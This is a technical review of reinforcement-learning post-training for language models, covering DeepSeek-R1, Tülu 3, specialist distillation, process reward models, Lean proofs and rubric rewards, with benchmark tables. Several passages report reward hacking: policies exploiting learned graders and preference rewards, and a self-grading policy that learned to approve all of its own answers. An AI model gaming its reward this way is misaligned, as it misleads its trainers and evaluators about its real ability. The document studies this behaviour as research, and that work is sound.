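- With a weaker KL penalty, the average over all tests usually fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The model was over-optimising: it became better at earning the reward and worse at other things.
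- Starting from the supervised model instead of the DPO model led to the same training reward, but the policy had to move further, and test scores were usually lower.
- PPO's value network worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model. A product of preference training thus helped even where its scores did not.

These experiments explain the design of the final recipe. They are less informative about larger runs, because each varied one choice and used short answers and a narrow set of problems.

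The best-known compute figures in the Tülu 3 report compare PPO with DPO in the preference stage. PPO against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO needed roughly 14 times the machine time. PPO also scored slightly lower, although the team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. The team therefore kept DPO for preferences and used PPO only for verifiable rewards, where the final runs took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the 405B model.

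### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

Two months before Tülu 3, OpenAI had announced o1, reporting much larger gains but giving far less detail. Two plots in the announcement showed accuracy on AIME rising with compute, one with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other with the compute the finished model spent on each answer. The trends were roughly straight on logarithmic compute axes, so each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. But the compute axes had no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much compute a given gain required. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the source of the rewards.

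DeepSeek filled in much of this when it released R1 in January 2025, and it later published an expanded account in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was based on the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English.

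R1 itself went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 800,000 answers. Most were correct reasoning sampled from the model of the second stage, and the rest covered writing and other general tasks.
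4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The next table gives scores after each stage for contest mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench) and chat (AlpacaEval).

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
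| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

On contest mathematics, the whole pipeline beat R1-Zero by less than one problem out of 30. R1 was 16 points better on LiveCodeBench and far better at chat, and the jump in chat came in the last stage, the only one with reward models for preferences. The second stage provides the clearest evidence for verifiable rewards, with gains of 15 points on AIME and 6 on LiveCodeBench over the previous checkpoint. The table does not establish that R1 needed all four stages, because DeepSeek published no version that omitted one. According to a press release from Nature Asia, R1 still showed no marked progress on some software engineering tasks, so not every checkable skill improved.

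The usual description of R1-Zero as "pure reinforcement learning" also needs a qualification. DeepSeek's supplementary material states that the base model had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and with them many worked-out chains of reasoning. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data in the last phase of pre-training. These scores cannot settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

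Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared in the same week as R1 and reached 77.5% on AIME 2024. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used a group average instead of a value network and did not reward individual steps. It allowed attempts of up to 128,000 tokens and penalised needless length. Two teams reached almost the same score with similar methods, so it is less likely that either result was luck. Kimi k1.5 is harder to examine than R1 because Moonshot released neither its weights nor its data.

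### What separated R1 from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 and R1-Zero both rewarded correct answers, but their setups differed in several ways, and Tülu 3 gained a few points while R1-Zero gained more than sixty.

Tülu 3 was built on Llama 3.1, and R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which came out several months later and has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable with leading models from about 2024, which suggests that the method needs a base model with a certain level of ability. Tülu 3's models had also learned a short, tidy style of answer in two earlier training stages, whereas R1-Zero was free to develop its own. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions can hold a model back because they leave out reflection and checking.

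The limit on answer length may have mattered even more. Tülu 3's answers could not exceed 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room to correct a mistake by starting again. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens, raised to 65,536 later in the run.

R1-Zero also trained for much longer. It made about 10,400 updates on 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, while the 8B Tülu 3 run was set for 100,000 attempts. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 140,000 GPU-hours, about 270 times as many as the 8B Tülu 3 run and 12 times as many as the 405B run, ignoring differences between the GPUs. The problems were also harder than Tülu 3's. A quarter of Tülu 3's prompts came from GSM8K, where even the 8B model started above 84% and so had little left to learn.

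A less visible difference is in the algorithm's settings. PPO's parameter λ controls how far it relies on the value network's predictions in the middle of an answer. With λ = 1, a token's advantage depends only on the final reward and the prediction at that token. With λ = 0.95, the final reward's direct share in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end shrinks to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the rest of its influence comes through the value network. When DeepSeek compared the two settings on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and almost as well at 1. Tülu 3 used 0.95, which may have hurt its results somewhat, though DeepSeek tested a different model and Lambert and colleagues did not try other values.

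Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two recipes, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap. The comparison does rule out reading Tülu 3 as evidence that verifiable rewards can only make small improvements to an otherwise finished model.

### Olmo 3 and the question of disclosure

Outsiders need more than a description to separate such factors. Lambert calls the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Think (November 2025) the most comprehensive open documentation of a reasoning model's training so far. The institute released the data and a checkpoint for every stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The later stages follow the same order as Tülu 3's, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then verifiable rewards, but the amount of training is closer to R1's. The last run, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, used 220 GPUs for nearly four weeks, or a little under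 150,000 GPU-hours. R1's reinforcement learning took about as many GPU-hours for a much larger model.

With these releases, another team can start from the DPO checkpoint and change only the reward, or leave out DPO and measure what is lost. It can also search the pre-training text for benchmark questions. It can't do either with R1, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the data. A high score on an old contest may partly reflect problems the model saw in training, and outsiders have to trust that the developer filtered them out.

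DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, which is typical. Lambert's chapter on reasoning lists 26 notable reports from 2025. Developers released the weights for 24 of these projects, but all or most of the data for only ten.

### Specialist teachers and one student

R1's four stages all trained one model. Developers who wanted the same model to prove theorems, fix repositories, search the web and chat found that training on one task could undo progress on another. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, for example, chat training erased a model's gains in mathematics. A different recipe became common in 2026. According to Lambert, Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

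In this recipe, the developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples. The developer then trains copies of this model as specialists, each with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model, the student, learns from all the specialists by *on-policy distillation*. The student attempts a task, the developer gives the attempt to the specialist for that kind of task, and the specialist's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal.

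In most versions, the loss is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, averaged over the tokens of the student's own attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where T(x) is the teacher for prompt x. The cheapest way to estimate the gradient looks only at the token that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

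$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The formula is the same as in self-distillation from error messages, except that the teacher is a specialist instead of the model itself. If the student assigns a token a probability of 40% and the teacher assigns it 80%, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely.

This loss is closely related to reinforcement learning. If a specialist had reached the exact optimum π* for its reward, a student that moved towards it in reverse KL would be maximising the specialist's KL-regularised objective, with a signal for every token instead of one score at the end. The student needs no verifier at this stage because the specialist has already been trained on the verifier's feedback. However, the loss limits the student to what the specialist can do, since minimising it fully would reproduce the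 specialist, including its mistakes.

Developers vary the number of teachers and the loss. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and the forward divergence, computed on each teacher's 32 most likely tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and a loss consisting only of the reverse divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses more than ten teachers to train one student and reports that this stage entirely replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties, so that a single model could offer all three.

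DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position because, it says, the single-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable. It gives no figures to support this. The closest published comparison, described next, suggests the opposite, although on a much smaller model.

### How well distillation merges the specialists

Xiaomi's own scores are strong but uneven. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student before distillation, the best available teacher and the student afterwards on twelve benchmarks, including these five:

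| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched its teachers in mathematics and code, but in web research it recovered less than a third of the teacher's lead, and its creative writing got worse. These results, from Xiaomi's own table, contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". The table also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary outcome reward to the advantage. That reward could explain why the student sometimes passed its teacher, though chance is enough to explain leads of 0.2 or 0.6 points. According to *Toward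 Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the next version, MiMo-V2.5, kept the outcome reward to raise the limit that the teachers set on the student's performance. It also used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, to keep the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would guide it badly.

A later paper from the same company, *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), shows how the choice of benchmarks can shape a result. It reports the same model's scores again, but only where the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. This criterion is reasonable, but it excludes web research and creative writing, and the largest loss in the new table is 2.2 points.

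The paper's main experiment is much more valuable because it compares alternative recipes from one starting point, which training reports usually don't do. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and compared several ways of combining the three skills in one model. The last column gives the share of the specialists' gains that each method recovered, averaged over the three fields.

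| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist for each field | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| RL on all fields mixed | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| RL on one field after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Supervised training on specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
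| Combining the specialists' weights | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

On-policy distillation scored highest overall, but only slightly above mixed reinforcement learning. Most of the difference comes from 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is eight tasks out of 500 in a single evaluation, and the two methods are level on AIME. The comparison with supervised training is more informative because distillation and supervised training both used the same specialists as teachers. The student recovered more of the specialists' performance when it wrote the attempts itself, especially in software engineering, where one attempt can take 50 turns and an early departure from the teacher's path leads to situations that the teacher's answers never covered. Online training also outperformed offline training in smaller experiments.

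Ma and colleagues also stress efficiency. The student reached the specialists' level with about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in instruction following and in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. But training the specialists had already taken about as many samples as mixed training, so distillation adds to the total. The developer's gain is mostly organisational. Teams can work in parallel, each with its own settings, and a failed run in one field does not force the others to start again.

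The choice of teacher mattered more than its strength. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and better model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell from 65.3 to 51.6. With this teacher and a loss computed on its 64 most likely tokens instead of the sampled token, training collapsed and the score dropped to 0.4. The two losses had performed about equally well with the original specialists, so the single-token estimate did not cause the instability here. At the start of training, the new teacher's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were. The new teacher gave many of the student's tokens low probability, so training mostly penalized them, which made the student's answers less varied without improving them.

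Nvidia uses distillation in the middle of its pipeline to recover lost performance. Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on one group of tasks after another and noticed that some scores slipped. They then distilled from the best earlier checkpoint for each field. The mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning, so in mathematics distillation restored an ability that later training had weakened. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO raised it to 91.0% in 25. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning from a reward model reached 80.7 in 160. As with Xiaomi's figures, the step counts exclude the teachers' training, and the Arena-Hard teacher had itself been trained with reinforcement learning from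 a reward model.

DeepSeek gives no comparison to support its claim that distillation avoids the losses of mixed training. DeepSeek V4 also differs from its predecessor in architecture, size and pre-training data, so a better score would not show whether replacing that one stage of training helped.

All these evaluations measure how well the student does on the kinds of task it trained on. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested longer problems. In a small artificial setting, they trained a teacher on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations and distilled it into a student. The student recovered 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

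The gap was wider with Qwen3-8B. Students of single specialists reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier mathematics benchmarks but fell 8.6 points below the original model on the harder ones. The specialists themselves had fallen 11.4 points, so the students inherited only part of the loss. Students of several teachers also lost 11.2 points, and models from mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7. Tasks that needed two skills at once, such as programming with very long inputs, were harder still, and students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on them.

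The first of these results looks stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues counted a benchmark as outside the training range if at least one specialist had lost 3% or more on it, so some forgetting by the specialists was guaranteed by definition. A second experiment avoids this problem because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, had not gone through that training and was better than the student on most tests. The student still ended 3 points below its starting score on the hard benchmarks. Narrow data is the likely cause, since a single run might use only GSM8K. When the researchers combined a stronger teacher with broader data, the forgetting disappeared. Large developers distil on much broader mixtures and may avoid the forgetting, but their reports rarely include tests that would detect it.

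### Where human preferences still enter

All these pipelines still include preference training, but its position has changed. It came before training with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 and last in R1. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

In the specialist recipe, preferences are one field among several. Xiaomi has a language model grade answers for helpfulness and safety against written criteria and reference answers, and uses the grades as rewards. Nvidia includes a teacher trained on human preferences, then adds a further round of preference training after distillation. Nvidia put training on strict instructions before preference training because the instruction training had made answers less appealing to the judges in chat tests, while preference training afterwards did little harm to instruction following.

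DeepSeek V4 departs furthest from the InstructGPT design. The policy itself, rather than a separate reward model, judges answers using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this requires only minimal human annotation and works better than using a conventional reward model, but it doesn't give the number of annotations or report a comparison run.

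## Experiments on grading steps, proofs and open-ended answers

A verifier that checks only final answers gives full credit to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. It also can't grade a proof, which has to be judged by its steps, or an essay, which has no reference answer to compare it with. Researchers have therefore built more detailed graders, but most of these are trained models that also make mistakes. Experiments with them use one judge to set the reward during training and another to measure the result. A measured gain is weaker evidence of improvement if both judges tend to make the same mistakes.

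### Scores for single steps

An outcome reward usually gives wasted and decisive steps the same credit, whereas a *process reward model* scores each step separately. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained at OpenAI on human labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems with one step per line, and labelers marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained the reward model on the labels up to the first mistake. The released dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model must have missed an error in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance as choosing them in roughly this way.

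The model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 97% each give a score of 0.74 and twenty give 0.54, so the score also favours short solutions.

Lightman and colleagues used these scores only to select solutions, not for reinforcement learning. They sampled many solutions to each test problem, took the one the reward model scored highest, and checked its final answer. This solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, which became the benchmark MATH-500. The team had added the other 4,500 problems from the original test set to the training data. On 234 questions from newer exams, selection with the process reward model was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which learns only whether final answers are right, and 61.3% for a majority vote.

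The team had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so it ran a fairer comparison on a small scale. The large process reward model replaced the labelers, and the team trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from answer matching, which accepts solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

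Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. A second model wrote eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the step counted as good if at least one of them reached the known answer. A softer label is the share that reached it, so three successes out of eight give 0.375. Both labels measure whether the solution can still succeed, which differs from whether the step is right. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the known answer, the step will count as good 57% of the time.

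The researchers then trained two models with PPO, giving a reward after every step. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| PPO with step scores | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

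Step scores improved results by 0.8 to 2.4 points over outcome scores. Results were measured by answer matching, so a bias in the reward model could not inflate them. But the outcome scores also came from a learned model, even though the training problems had known answers, so the table does not show that step scores beat a verifier that checks against those answers.

### Process rewards after DeepSeek-R1

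DeepSeek trained R1 without process rewards, and its report lists them among the approaches that failed, for three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels do not scale. Third, a policy learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader complicates the training run. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

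Later work supports these doubts. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) says that naively relying on process scores as the main reward is problematic, because a policy can exploit systematic flaws in the grader.

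One response is to let step scores decide only between attempts that the verifier cannot separate. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, sort a group of attempts by correctness first and by process score second. The attempt at rank ρ in a group of G gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}.$$

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and compared several ways of combining the same two rewards. The last column averages seven mathematics benchmarks.

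| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4 | 9.8 | 28.0 |
| Verifier only, GRPO | 64.3 | 18.6 | 37.4 |
| Process score only, GRPO | 67.9 | 13.4 | 36.4 |
| Equal mix, GRPO | 67.8 | 14.3 | 37.5 |
| 80% verifier, 20% process score, GRPO | 68.1 | 18.5 | 39.5 |
| Correctness first, then process score (G3PO) | 70.3 | 22.7 | 42.1 |

Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the strict priority of the verifier. This is doubtful because, by their own analysis, the mix with 80% verifier reward also ranks every correct attempt above every wrong one. The last 2.6 points must have another cause. It could be the even spacing of the advantages, or chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single run. The even spacing can also make training increase the probability of wrong attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct, the best two wrong attempts get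 advantages of +0.86 and +0.29, whereas GRPO on the verifier's reward would give each wrong attempt −0.58.

In some tasks, rules can check the steps, so no learned grader is needed. For example, reviewers of clinical trials answer a fixed series of questions to decide whether a trial's design could have distorted its results. Pronesti and colleagues report that a model trained with a rule-based check on each of these answers averaged 60.8% on three test sets, compared with 59.5% for G3PO and 57.7% for GRPO with outcome rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning written as a program, where each operation declares its allowed input and output types. Such checks need no labels, but a check on types alone would miss a plausible but wrong number.

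Training on outcomes may also improve how well a model judges steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a solution is correct and rewards it only for a correct verdict. Attempts that identify the faulty step are more likely to reach the right verdict, so the reward reinforces step checking without step labels.

### Proofs that a program can check

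Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so it does not reward a convincing mistake, as a process reward model can. However, it checks the proof only against the formal statement. If the problem was translated into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof can fail to solve the original problem.

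Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, used reinforcement learning to find Lean proofs. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some of the proofs took up to three days. Lean was used both to set the reward and to confirm the proofs. Using the same checker for both does no harm as long as it does not accept invalid proofs.

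Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, used Lean to reward reasoning in ordinary language. The model receives some facts and a claim, and must say whether the claim is true, false or undecided. In each response it argues for all three possibilities and writes Lean proofs for "true" and "false". The method computes a separate advantage for each argument, which affects only that argument's tokens, and another for the final answer, which affects the whole response.

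On 1,700 questions from six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.7%. Translating the questions into Lean raised the average to 90.0% before any training. Training with GRPO on the final answers gave 92.7%, and training with separate rewards for each argument gave 93.7%. The complete system reached 96.5%, but it could repair rejected proofs up to three times during the test using Lean's error messages.

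A control run with random rewards reached 91.9%, so about 70% of GRPO's gain did not depend on which answers were right. Rewards based on Lean added only one more point. Swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments cut accuracy to 72.8%, so the model did respond to the Lean-based rewards. The researchers kept only questions whose translations passed Lean's checks, so the results do not cover questions that are hard to formalise, where an exact checker is least useful.

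### A trained grader of written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and used its grades as rewards. They report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. To train it, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

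With this reward, a grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore had experts rate whether the faults in the grader's reports existed and justified the score, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to produce the same ratings. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the gain may come from the grader learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

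The model that writes proofs must also grade its own work. If s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ the writer's own score and m the rating of the writer's self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

When m = 1, scoring a flawed proof accurately raises the writer's reward, but writing a better proof raises it more. A perfect proof that the writer scores correctly receives a reward of 1. A proof worth 0.5 receives 0.62 if the writer scores it accurately and 0.50 if the writer calls it perfect. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the writer scores it accurately and 0 if the writer calls it perfect.

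As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof got a low label if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, and a label of 1 if it confirmed no reported faults. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced the human experts. The paper says the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no rate of agreement.

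For the hardest problems, the system started from 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then revised the best for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 examinations. Experts marked the final proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

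The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. Because people marked these proofs, the results are good evidence that the system had not merely learned to get high scores from its grader. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but this is weaker evidence because the final grader marked the proofs and only DeepSeek's model had trained against graders of that kind. The contest scores also do not show how much using the trained grader as a reward helped, since the team did not run the same search with a model trained only on final answers.

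Repeated grading helps only if the attempts differ. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of catching an error, at least one of 64 attempts will almost certainly catch it. If the grader never recognises the error, all 64 will miss it, whereas Lean would reject the step.

### Rubrics as rewards

A medical answer or an essay has no proof to check, but a reader can often say what a good one should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn each question and a reference answer into a list of weighted criteria. *Essential* criteria cover critical facts and safety, *important* criteria cover key reasoning, *optional* criteria cover style or extra depth, and *pitfalls* cover common mistakes. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

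Suppose the question is how to treat a small burn at home, and the policy writes four answers, A to D. The criteria and weights here are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: cool the burn under running water | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Important: say when to see a doctor | 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Optional: cover it with a clean dressing | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
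| Pitfall: does not suggest ice or butter | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Score** | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.60 | −0.53 | 0.00 | −1.07 |

The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.156. Answer C recommends something harmful but scores higher than B, which is only incomplete. If the pitfall had a weight of 4.5 instead of 3, B would score 0.70 and C 0.67, so the order of the two answers depends on the weight someone chose for the pitfall.

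On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, Gunjal and colleagues' best method scored more than a quarter higher in relative terms than training on a judge's single overall rating. Like the method's training, HealthBench grades answers using rubrics and a language model judge. Its criteria come from physicians, which makes the test partly independent, but an answer that mentions every expected point in a form a model easily recognises would do well in both training and testing.

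Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone. This agrees with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who also mixed two kinds of reward but used a reward model instead of rubrics for the half of the training that had no verifier.

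### Checklists and self-verification

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tests model-graded criteria more cleanly by using exact rules to measure the result but not to train the model. Its requests include checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A grader model answered them, and the reward depended on the share of items passed. Exact rules then scored the trained model on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions.

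The policy was Cohere's Command R7B after further supervised training on mathematics and code. The graders were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Reward during training | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Checklist, 20B grader | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Checklist, 120B grader | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| One overall verdict, 120B grader | 85.6 | 88.0 | 39.2 |
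| Exact rules | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

Checklist rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain that exact rules did. The final scoring used rules, so an overgenerous grader could not have produced this result. The researchers reported the best of several learning rates for each setting, which may slightly inflate the scores of all the trained models.

Splitting a request into a checklist of requirements helped when the grader was weak. With the 20B grader, an overall verdict led to 80.8% on IFEval, 3.4 points less than the checklist, while with the 120B grader the overall verdict was slightly better. The 20B model approved only 48% of the answers that satisfied every rule when it judged them as a whole, but it recognised 87% of the requirements that were met when it judged each one separately. Averaging K independent judgements also reduces the noise, to a variance of at most 1/(4K). However,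 a checklist gives partial credit, so an answer that meets two of three requirements earns some reward even though it fails the request.

The source of the checklist mattered as much as the grader. After 200 steps with the 20B grader, training gave 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4% with R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints.

Dash and colleagues also tried to do without an outside grader. Using the fixed starting model as the grader produced no gain. When the policy graded its own answers using the parameters being trained, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, because approving everything raised the reward more easily than answering better. The team stabilised training with labelled grading examples, the model's own recent answers and a penalty for approving items in answers that had failed overall. The best run reached 77.0%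 after 100 steps, a modest gain that still relied on correct labels from outside.

When a verifier supplies the labels, training a model to judge solutions can work about as well as training it to solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One copy earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for deciding whether its own solutions were correct. Answer matching determined correctness in both cases. On six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.9% after learning to solve and 38.4% after learning to judge, and the copy that learned to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. The smaller models scored slightly higher after learning to judge than after learning to solve.

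The paper also claims that learning to solve, by contrast, does not make a model better at judging. Its figures support this for the smaller models. When judging another model's solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points from learning to solve and 16.7 from learning to judge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two gains were similar, at 4.4 and 5.0 points.

### Reasoning without a verifier

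R1 learned to reason at length because long reasoning led to more correct answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether training with a preference reward model could have the same effect in conversation. The policy reasons before writing its reply, and the reward model scores the result. This method scored 3 to 7 points higher than standard RLHF on three chat benchmarks and 1 to 3 points higher on other tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge.

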